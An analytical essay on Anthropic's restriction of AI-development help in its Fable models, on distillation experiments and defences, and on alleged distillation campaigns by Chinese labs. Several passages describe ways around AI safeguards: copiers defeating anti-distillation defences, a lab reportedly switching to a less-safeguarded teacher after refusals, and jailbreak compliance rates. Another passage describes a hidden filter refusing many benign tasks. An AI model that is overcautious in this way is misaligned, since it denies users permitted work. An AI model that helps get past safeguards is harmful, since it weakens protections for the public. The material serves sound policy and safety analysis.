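Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. The company said "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

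This explanation is probably partly right, because Fable 5's visible filters were very broad. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line programming tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts hit a safety refusal and fell back to Opus 4.8. But the explanation also means that Anthropic chose to release the model earlier rather than be open with its customers. Lambert replied in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that a company that can't meet its safety targets shouldn't release the model.

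The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic changed the disclosure but kept the restriction. Anthropic also gave a reason that was not in the original passage. A spokesperson told Fortune that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the limits stop adversaries from using Claude to erode that lead, for example by optimising their own chips.

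In the revised system card, dated 11 June, Anthropic kept its concern about less careful developers and its reference to the terms of service, but dropped the remark about models accelerating their own development. It called the limits "competitive use safeguards" in a heading elsewhere in the document.

I wouldn't make too much of Anthropic's change of reasons, though such changes can be a sign of pretext. Chip design was among its original examples, and the Risk Report had already mentioned the democracies' lead. Still, the chip argument is separate, and it gives little reason to restrict an American university that trains models on ordinary Nvidia chips.

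### Where the restriction stands now

Anthropic kept the limit in Fable 5.1, whose system card is dated 1 September. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the limit covers a narrow set of tasks. These now include writing kernels (the low-level programs that run on AI chips) for "certain non-standard chips". Anthropic doesn't define that phrase. The phrase might mean Chinese chips, which would match the national security argument, but it could also cover a start-up's experimental processor.

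The limit has become less prominent in Anthropic's safety documents. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has no heading for it, and the introduction gives only biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted areas. But the company's guide to refusals, which covers Fable 5.1, still lists AI development as a separate category.

Anthropic has also extended the limit to a cheaper line of models, though not consistently. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the limit applies to Opus 5.5, and flagged requests go to Opus 5, which has no such limit. Yet Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* quotes Anthropic describing Opus 5 as comparable to Fable 5 on many evaluations and ahead of it on some. Opus 5 may be weaker at the tasks that worry Anthropic. If it isn't, a developer can avoid the restriction by selecting Opus 5 instead.

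The original fallback, Opus 4.8, still gave developers a strong assistant. On a test of speeding up a small model's training, it averaged a speed-up of about 33 times, compared with 70 for Mythos 5. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow quoted by The Next Web, thought the restriction could nearly stop Chinese labs from using Anthropic's newest model to speed up their work. He may be right about that model, but the limit probably slows rivals without stopping them, since a developer who fell back to Opus 4.8 would have kept nearly half of the speed-up on this one test.

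The filter's error rate is hard to judge from outside. When Anthropic made the limit visible, it warned that users might see more false positives. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained in June that Fable 5 was degrading its work on running AI models on graphics chips. A reader of Lambert's newsletter said a question about an obscure 2012 paper on reinforcement learning had set off the classifier, but didn't say which category the question fell into.

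By September, Anthropic counted AI development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. But it gave no separate figure for AI development, and it acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger the filter. The filter checks files and search results as well as the user's own words, so a student who asks Fable 5 to summarise a folder of papers could end up with a weaker model because one paper describes distributed training.

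Academic and open-model researchers have no announced way to get an exemption. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but it names none for AI research. Users can report a wrongful block, but that doesn't help a university group that does study distributed training. Lambert asked Anthropic to verify the identities of academics and nonprofit researchers and give them access without the safeguards. He argues that science depends on independent people testing each other's ideas, so it can't advance inside a single company.

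Vetted partners may face fewer limits on AI development work than academics do. Anthropic gives them Mythos 5 with the "relevant safeguards lifted". If those safeguards include this limit, Google, a Glasswing partner that builds rival models, could have a less restricted version than a university does. Google's contract would still forbid it from using Claude to build a competitor.

OpenAI and Google also forbid customers from building competing models, but neither appears to have announced a technical limit like this one. Understanding AI judged in June that Fable 5's safety filters were almost certainly stricter overall than any other frontier model's. We can't rule out a hidden limit at another company, however, since outsiders learned about Anthropic's from what Anthropic itself published.

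### Openness, fit and equal limits

Anthropic was only partly open about the limit. It published the rule, the methods and the estimated effect, and it mentioned its non-compete terms alongside the danger. A company using safety purely as a pretext would have had little reason to do any of this. But Anthropic also hid the limit from the people it affected when they most needed to know, which shows it was willing to sell some customers a worse product than they thought they were buying. The secrecy is weak evidence of motive, because a hidden limit would have slowed a reckless lab and a careful competitor equally.

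The limit fits the stated danger better than the non-compete clause does. A start-up that trains a small model to write menus doesn't need a frontier pretraining pipeline or its own chips, so Fable 5 should still help it. We would expect such a limit from a company worried about the pace of frontier development, but also from one worried mainly about its biggest rivals.

The limits fit Anthropic's stated concern about developers without commensurate safeguards less well, because a lab with excellent safeguards loses the same help as a reckless one. Anthropic could vet AI developers, as it already vets biologists and security specialists, which would answer the possible objection that a classifier can assess only the request and not the lab behind it.

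Anthropic's labels also suggest a competitive motive. Its guide to refusals defines the biology and cyber categories by the harm an answer could enable, but defines the AI development category by whether the answer could help someone build "competing AI models". The guide's first version for Fable 5 already used that definition. Perhaps the guide cites the contract simply because the contract gives Anthropic a clear right to refuse. Even so, the definition gives API customers a commercial rule without identifying any danger.

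Howard's criticism about equal limits is largely right. Anthropic used Mythos 5 extensively in its own research while weakening Fable 5 for others. That research adds to the danger if the danger comes from the overall pace of AI development. If the danger is careless developers, Anthropic can consistently exempt itself, but it then has to show that it is more careful than they are.

In February, Anthropic claimed that its models posed very low risk from automated research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the claim, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. METR's later tests of Mythos 5 were more reassuring, suggesting that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

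Anthropic's beliefs about its role make its safety and competitive motives especially hard to separate. It argued in the Risk Report that staying at the frontier lets it develop practical safety measures and makes its warnings credible, though it said it would not preserve that position "at all costs". A company that believes this has a safety reason to hold back almost any serious rival.

Competition was part of the reason for the limit, since Anthropic cited its ban on competing models in the original passage. That doesn't show that the safety concern was false or which reason mattered more. A better test would be whether Anthropic gave Fable 5's full help with AI development to a rival that agreed to outside audits of its safeguards. Anthropic would then be giving up a commercial advantage because its stated concern no longer applied.

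## Experiments on what distillation copies

The safety argument against unauthorised distillation holds only if a student model gains real ability from its teacher but does not gain the teacher's safeguards. Researchers can test both conditions without inside access to a rival lab, by training a student on a teacher's outputs and comparing it with a student that had different training or none. The evidence on ability is better than the evidence on safeguards.

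### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained student models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best students' answers as equal or better.

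Standard tests gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before the training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The students had mostly learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before the training and 81% of the time after it. The student's tone was also more authoritative, so crowd workers without expertise missed its mistakes.

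Narrow copying worked much better. After training on about 6,000 questions and answers of the same kind as the test, the 13-billion-parameter student scored 27, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that small developers would gain more from a better base model (the model that pretraining produces) than from more imitation.

The experiment used short chatbot answers and base models that were weak even by 2024 standards, so its findings don't fully describe distillation today. If they did, providers would have little to fear from it, commercially or otherwise.

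### Training on reasoning traces

Models that write out long reasoning traces provided better training data for distillation. A student model trained only on the answer to a maths problem gets no example of how to reach it, whereas a trace also includes the intermediate steps, checks and abandoned attempts. Base models had improved too, so by 2025 a student often already had the relevant facts and mainly had to learn how to use them.

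DeepSeek tested distillation on its own R1 model in January 2025. It used R1 to prepare about 800,000 training examples and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on them. The student scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. DeepSeek also trained that Qwen model without a teacher, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. That version scored 47%. The comparison is a good one because both versions started from the same base model.

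Distillation may need far less data than that. In the same month, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 examples of reasoning from Google's Gemini. Its score on the 30 AIME problems rose from 8 to 15. So few examples can hardly have taught the model much new mathematics. They probably taught it to use what it had already learned, which fits the earlier finding about base models.

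Other experiments remove the reasoning and measure what the student loses. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compared small students trained on full reasoning with students trained only on final answers. It used two sets of maths problems, the easier GSM8K and the harder MATH:

| Student | GSM8K, full reasoning | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, full reasoning | MATH, answers only |
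|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 30.1% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 57.7% | 5.2% | 15.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 6.1% | 44.2% | 10.4% |

These gaps overstate what the student learned from the teacher's reasoning. Alibaba has reported that Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters solves more than 60% of GSM8K without the teacher's reasoning. A student that scores 6.1% has therefore lost most of that ability, presumably because it learned to give a number without working through the problem. Most of the 69-point gap is damage from bad training, and the teacher's reasoning may have added only about 10 points.

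The value of the reasoning also depends on the task. *DistillGuard* (2026) tried nine versions of various defences on three tests, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. In 26 of the 27 results, the student kept between 93% and 103% of the performance it reached with no defence. The exception was removing the reasoning on a set of maths problems, where the student kept 46%. Removing it made little difference on short programming exercises, perhaps because they need little working or because the student could already do them.

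### Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.8

Anthropic published a similar comparison, using much stronger models, when it described its new defences in October 2026. It trained a pretrained Claude model on either the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 or summaries of that reasoning. The test was SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The student scored 80.4% with full reasoning and 71.8% with summaries, as 许 reported.

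The 8.6-point gap amounts to 43 problems. If we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 2.7 points, so luck in the choice of problems is an unlikely explanation. That standard error doesn't include variation between training runs. Customers normally see summaries, so the gap is a reasonable estimate of what Anthropic withholds from a copier by hiding the full trace.

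*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the same pattern in its own tests. Student models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security work than those trained on high-level summaries, and they kept the advantage after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

But we can't tell from the two Claude scores how much the student gained from Opus 4.8 overall without a baseline, the score of the same pretrained model after comparable training without Opus 4.8's outputs. To take two invented baselines, if the score were 70%, full reasoning would have added 10.4 points and summaries 1.8, so hiding the trace would have removed more than four-fifths of the copier's gain. If it were 40%, full reasoning would have added 40.4 points and summaries 31.8, so a copier who saw only summaries would have lost only about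 a fifth of the gain.

The student was also Anthropic's own model, so the result is weaker evidence about other developers' models. A pretrained Claude probably learned from much the same data as Opus 4.8, which might make Opus 4.8's reasoning easier to learn. The student may also be a better base model than most copiers have. A weaker base might gain more from full reasoning because it has more to learn, or less because it cannot follow the steps, so the gap for a rival's model could be 3 points or 20.

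Work on "subliminal learning" gives another reason to be careful with students from the same family as their teacher. Researchers showed in 2025 that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, and *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) builds on that result. In the original experiments, the effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Those experiments tested preferences and behaviour, not programming, so we can't assume that skill transfers the same way.

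Hiding the reasoning also has drawbacks for safety. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong, ideally before the agent deletes something. Summaries only partly solve this because, as *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) points out, they can introduce errors and obscure key steps.

### How to judge a defence

Whether a defence against distillation works depends on what kind of copier its designers assumed. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) showed this with antidistillation sampling, an academic defence that alters a teacher model's choice of words so that its answers stay useful to readers but make poor training material. The researchers, at ETH Zurich, used the same models and 5,231 GSM8K problems as the defence's designers.

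In the original tests, the defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%. The teacher's loss is a serious drawback, because paying customers get the worse answers too. The tests also assumed a copier who only collects each answer once and trains on it. When Libon and colleagues assumed a somewhat more capable copier, the student's accuracy fell by only a few percent in some cases.

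They also compared the students with an undistilled baseline. At its stronger settings, the defence had seemed to push students below that baseline, which would mean that training on the teacher's answers made them worse. With a slightly more capable copier and the same defence, the students beat the baseline at every setting that left the teacher reasonably accurate.

Libon and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims that a defence works to specify how many requests the copier can send, how many different problems it has to ask about, and what the provider's API lets it do. They warn that a defence claimed without these details can be worse than none, because providers and policymakers may rely on it and stop looking for a better one.

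*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a copier who seems to have gained little straight after distillation can gain much more from later training. It studied one defence on small models and did not test Anthropic's. The same could still be true in the Opus 4.8 experiment, because a real copier might keep training past the point where Anthropic's student stopped. Allouah (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tested leading defences on maths problems and found that students who adapt to a defence recover substantially more ability than the usual tests suggest. OpenAI's gap did survive light reinforcement learning, but a commercial lab would use much more.

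If determined copiers can get past these defences at some expense, the defences may delay a dangerous model but won't prevent one. Even a short delay could be worth a lot to a provider trying to keep its lead.

### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic's claim about safeguards has changed slightly. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation were "unlikely to retain those safeguards". In October it wrote that companies had in practice released such models "without proportionally robust safeguards". The October claim is about what developers choose to do before release, which no training experiment can test.

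The February version is partly true by definition, because a student model cannot copy safeguards that run outside the original model. Experiments can test only the safeguards trained into the model itself, mainly its refusal of harmful requests.

In the 2023 imitation study, the student models' output became less toxic as they trained on more ChatGPT data. Gudibande and colleagues attributed this to the students learning to abstain as ChatGPT did. The students started from models with little or no safety training, so they had few safeguards to lose.

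Later experiments mostly used students that already refused harmful requests, and distillation often made them worse at refusing. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three small open models safer by training them on OpenAI's o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. Most of those responses were refusals. After training, Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, gave unsafe answers to 21.6% of the test prompts, up from 5.0%. The rate rose from 5.7% to 8.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3 and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Meta's Llama 3, though the change for Llama 3 was small enough to be chance.

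So even a developer who tries to copy a teacher's refusals can end up with a model that refuses less. About a third of o1-mini's responses gave careful, partial help on borderline harmful subjects, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that these had contributed to the drop in refusals. Removing them reduced or reversed the drop, depending on the model. The students' maths scores also fell by about 5 to 8 points, which suggests that the training did some general damage as well as weakening their refusals.

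General damage is a problem for the safety claim, since a lab that never distils anything also trains its models further. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, included the comparison we need. They trained three students on 15,000 harmless instructions, once with a larger model from the same family as a teacher and once with only the reference answers in the data set. The table gives the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, when the training examples were in an ordinary chat format:

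| Student | Before training | After training without a teacher | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Distillation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, although the training data contained nothing harmful and the teachers had safety training. In Llama, distillation weakened safety far more than training without a teacher did, but in Qwen the two had about the same effect. The results also depended heavily on the format of the examples, and with a plainer format, distillation left Qwen almost unchanged. The students learned from their teachers' word probabilities as well as from text, so distillation from text alone might have a different effect.

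A developer could also miss a loss of this kind. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) tested small models on questions that invite a stereotyped answer but allow the model to decline. Where the original model declined consistently, distilled students gave stereotyped answers to some of the questions it had refused, and did so more often than students trained with ordinary fine-tuning. Their overall refusal rate hardly changed, so counting refusals alone would not have shown that the safeguards had weakened.

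Other results are mixed. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning model protected private information better than the ordinary version did. In one test, they leaked it in 49.7% of cases, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary version. But they also refused 32% of harmless prompts about moral questions, up from 0.5%. They had become worse at telling when to use their safeguards, rather than simply losing them.

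Developers can transfer refusals if they design the training to do so. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher altered to refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests, and the student learned safer behaviour from it without becoming too cautious to be useful. The method requires control over the teacher's internal workings. A copier doesn't have that control over another company's model, but it can apply the method to its own model or use another kind of safety training. Missing safeguards in a copied model are therefore partly its developer's choice.

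The most direct evidence that distillation can be dangerous comes from a January 2026 study by researchers from Anthropic, the data company Scale AI, and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They found that training another model on a safeguarded model's outputs can recover some harmful capability.

The harm from distillation also depends on what the copier would have built otherwise. Suppose a lab that spends little on safety distils Claude and releases a model with weak safeguards. A model the lab built on its own would not have had Claude's safeguards either. Distillation may weaken the student's refusals somewhat, as it did for Llama, or strengthen them, as it did for the early imitators of ChatGPT. The main danger is that distillation makes the lab's model more capable without making the lab more careful. Judging how serious that danger is depends much more on the evidence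 about capability than on the evidence about lost refusals.

### From laboratory students to real rivals

In these experiments the student usually gets a single round of extra training, so researchers can attribute most of the change to the teacher. A commercial lab also has its own data, its own reinforcement learning and hundreds of engineers. Only the rival itself could measure how much it depended on distillation, by training its model again without the copied data. Providers' records of real campaigns show how much data the copiers took, but not how much it improved their models.

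The most informative results on ability also come from maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Programming is close to hacking, so the Opus 4.8 result is relevant to security. It is less relevant to biological weapons, where much of the difficulty may lie in laboratory work and in knowledge that a student model lacks. The 2023 study found that imitation generally transferred factual knowledge poorly, and the later success with reasoning traces doesn't show that this has changed.

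An experiment also cannot show why a provider enforces its terms. A company that feared proliferation and one that feared losing customers would both want to know how much their reasoning traces help a copier, and both would respond to a gap of 8.6 points by hiding the traces. Anthropic measured programming, which is among the skills its customers pay most for, but programming is also convenient to measure and obviously connected to hacking.

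## Distillation campaigns and their effect on rival models

The student models in those experiments learned from between a thousand and several hundred thousand examples. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have collected millions of exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and Claude's reply. Most of the evidence is in logs that only Anthropic can read.

### What the providers have counted

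In February 2026 Anthropic said three labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, covers seven labs and reports far larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July |
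| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure | |

The September counts total about 190 million, and Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of them. The counts cover periods that differ too much to rank the companies by total. For example, Moonshot has a larger total than DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's daily rate in July was more than three times Moonshot's average.

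An earlier accusation put Alibaba's figure much lower, at 28.8 million exchanges, made through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026), a news report from August. Both figures can be right if the earlier one covered a shorter period. Alibaba's traffic averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day from May to July and peaked at nearly 3 million, so it could have reached 28.8 million in ten to eighteen days. The account numbers are harder to reconcile. In September Anthropic described one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a second pool whose size it didn't give. It didn't explain the difference from the earlier count, and the two counts may overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

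DeepSeek's total rose about eighty-fold between the two reports. It may have copied more, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot had also begun secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and saving exchanges for training. Customers who thought they were using Kimi, Moonshot's model, were reading Claude's answers. Some had sent confidential material, including working passwords from Chinese companies.

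If that is true, it is a serious deception of those customers and makes the totals harder to interpret. Some exchanges served a customer and may never have entered a training set, since Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion". Most of Zhipu's exchanges went into cleaning data it had already collected. On the other hand, Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, but gives no count of them.

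Anthropic says it is highly confident about which lab was responsible for each campaign. In February it said that account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's requests matched the company's published product plans. It also said that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. An investigator would want this sort of evidence, but outsiders have only Anthropic's description of it.

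Other providers report similar activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, beginning in early July 2026, to extract protected reasoning. OpenAI said the operators had not broken its encryption or gained direct access to stored conversations. By November, OpenAI was banning thousands, sometimes tens of thousands, of linked accounts a week, according to the Chinese news report *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026).

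Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, which it thought was meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and said its systems had caught it in real time. Google also wrote that such attacks are mainly a risk to model developers and don't usually endanger ordinary users, because they leave the service and its data intact. That is closer to a commercial complaint than to Anthropic's warning about weapons, but Google makes a safety argument too. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports its concern that copied models could have frontier reasoning without Gemini's guardrails.

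The accused companies have given outsiders little evidence to weigh against the accusations. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, a Reuters story on the September accusations, includes no reply from any of them. DeepSeek did answer an older charge, that it had built R1 by copying OpenAI's models. During peer review of the R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, its researchers said that R1 had not been trained on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but they accepted that its base model had been trained on web pages containing AI-written text. That answer doesn't address the September accusations, which concern Claude and newer models than R1. The companies' silence is not an admission, since a company facing possible sanctions has good reason to say as little as it can.

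### From exchanges to tokens

To judge how much the exchanges could matter for training, we need to convert their count into tokens. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert did this for the February figures. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together.

Those per-exchange figures are plausible for an AI agent working on a program, but much of the text would be repeated. An agent usually resends the earlier conversation with every request, so Claude may read 20,000 tokens and write only 1,000 new ones. A copier mostly wants the new tokens, so the table adds a low assumption of 1,000 tokens per exchange to Lambert's two assumptions. It shows the results in billions of tokens.

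| Campaign | Exchanges | At 1,000 tokens each | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Moonshot, February report | 3.4 million | 3.4 | 34 | 85 |
| MiniMax, February report | 13 million | 13 | 130 | 325 |
| Alibaba, September report | 151 million | 151 | 1,510 | 3,775 |

Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of distillers' paid traffic. That total would be hard to reach if a typical exchange were only 1,000 tokens long, which gives some support to the higher assumptions about exchange length.

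Even Alibaba's total is modest compared with the data used in pretraining. The company pretrained Qwen3, its 2025 family of models, on about 36 trillion tokens. Its exchanges with Claude equal about a tenth of that under the highest assumption and 0.4% under the lowest.

The comparison looks very different for post-training, the later and much smaller stage in which a model learns to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Lambert's own team used 20 billion tokens of example answers for this stage of Olmo 3, an open model, and he thought ten times that amount would be very reasonable. On the lowest assumption, Alibaba collected more than seven times as many tokens as Olmo 3 used. If it discarded nine in ten exchanges as useless, it would still have kept 15 billion tokens.

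### Why a small campaign may matter

Post-training needs less data because the base model already has most of the knowledge. The Stanford group improved a Qwen model with 1,000 examples of Gemini's reasoning, while the smallest campaign on Anthropic's list involved 150,000 exchanges. Anthropic says distillation in its own research brought large gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these labs collected.

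Token counts also leave out some of the ways a strong model can help. According to Anthropic's February post, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and a grade used to train a student model may be a single number. Alibaba allegedly used Claude to build practice environments for its models and to help with research on their architecture. A lab can benefit without training on Claude's output, for example if Claude finds a bug that has been ruining a training run.

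Lambert nevertheless thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He guessed that a small team had been experimenting, and that most of the people training the model may not have known. He thought it extremely unlikely that Claude had been grading answers during a live reinforcement learning run, because the requests were spread over too many accounts.

He also had more general doubts. Researchers have often seen a strong teacher's outputs make a student worse, for reasons they can't predict, so using Claude's answers is itself a research problem. Large-scale reinforcement learning also limits what a copier can take, because the student has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts uses most of the computing power, and a teacher's answers can't replace them. As reinforcement learning makes up more of training, copied answers should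 matter less, although the teacher can still write the problems and grade the results.

### How much rivals depend on copying

In February, Anthropic claimed that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It was arguing at the time that export controls on chips work better than they appear to, so it had a policy interest in the claim. A good test would be to compare the progress of labs that distill rival models with that of similar labs that don't.

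ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, comes closest to such a comparison. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told researchers in 2023 not to distil rival models and accepted that progress would be slower. Stan, citing The Information, notes that several smaller Chinese labs have since overtaken ByteDance, including some that Anthropic accused of distilling models. Anthropic did not name ByteDance in its February accusations, and the company isn't among the seven labs in the September report.

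ByteDance fell behind even though it is far richer than Moonshot or MiniMax and can afford more computing power, so resources alone don't explain the result. The company also put a great deal of work into video generation and its Doubao chatbot, and it may have made worse research decisions. The example of one company isn't enough to separate these causes.

ByteDance's record is also uncertain. The Verge reported in December 2023 that the company had used OpenAI's models to develop its own, and OpenAI suspended its account. ByteDance said it had removed the GPT-generated data from its training set around the middle of that year. That is consistent with a ban introduced in 2023, but it means the company had copied from OpenAI's models before the ban, and outsiders can't confirm that everyone obeyed it afterwards.

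Another way to look at dependence is how far behind the copiers are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, matched each major open-weight release with the first public proprietary model to reach the same score on an index of many tests. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier, but only 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November.

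The lag doesn't show that Moonshot reached the frontier by copying. By Raschka's method, no public proprietary model had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's score before September. The exchanges Anthropic counted for Moonshot ended in July, so Kimi scored higher than any Claude model used in them. Moonshot may have switched to newer Claude models without being noticed, much as MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within a day of a Claude release. If not, Moonshot's own training must have contributed to the higher score. A distilled model can outperform the model it learned from. Lambert recalls a time when Claude Sonnet was better than the larger Opus model from which he thinks Anthropic had distilled it.

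Short lags also occurred before the campaigns Anthropic describes. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, and Meta had a huge supply of chips and little need to copy anyone. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. The lags don't shrink steadily as the reported copying grows.

Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model released on 1 December, was 177 days behind on 3 December, about three months further back than Kimi. Anthropic has not accused Amazon of distillation, so the difference is what we would expect if copying helped, but Kimi is also a much bigger model. In *Podcast #21*, a conversation with Florian Brand (Lambert 2026), Ergo ranks ahead of Zhipu's older GLM-5.3 on a related index, so copying evidently doesn't guarantee a lead over a company with plenty of chips.

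The size of the lag also depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Labs can tune their models to public tests, and Lambert thinks Chinese labs' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer than they are. Kimi may therefore be further behind than 93 days.

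Lambert's view of distillation seems to have shifted a little. In February he would not call it a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' post-training. By July he thought public research showed little effect but private briefings showed more. Outsiders will find those briefings hard to weigh, because the people who give them may have better data but also have the strongest interest in the conclusion. From the public evidence, I think distillation saves these labs some weeks or months on particular skills but doesn't explain most of what they can do.

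### Hacking skills in GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Most of the campaigns targeted programming, tool use and reasoning, the capabilities Claude's customers pay for, so they fit the commercial complaint at least as well as the safety claim. Anthropic's most direct evidence of danger is its accusation against Zhipu, which builds the GLM models and operates abroad as Z.ai.

Anthropic alleges that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of leading American models. The company says Zhipu's researchers started with Claude Fable but gave up after its cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, specifically because they judged that those models had weaker safeguards. They used the other company's model as the main teacher and Claude mostly to grade its answers.

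An independent test showed that GLM-5.3 has dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A criminal who can do this can attack users before they receive the update.

Epoch's result doesn't establish where the skill came from. Zhipu trains its own models on large amounts of code, and being good at programming is part of being good at hacking.

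In Anthropic's account of Fable, a safeguard against hacking stopped Zhipu. That safeguard applies to every customer, whether or not they compete with Anthropic. In the case closest to the danger that providers describe, then, a safety measure seems to have worked without the non-compete clause. But Zhipu still found another teacher model, so the measure protected Anthropic's model better than it protected the public.

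The best government evidence on safeguards concerns a model released before any of the campaigns in the table. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of DeepSeek's models, including R1-0528, which came out in May 2025. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This supports Anthropic's statement that the Chinese labs release capable models without matching safeguards, but the tests did not examine whether distillation had weakened R1-0528's refusals.

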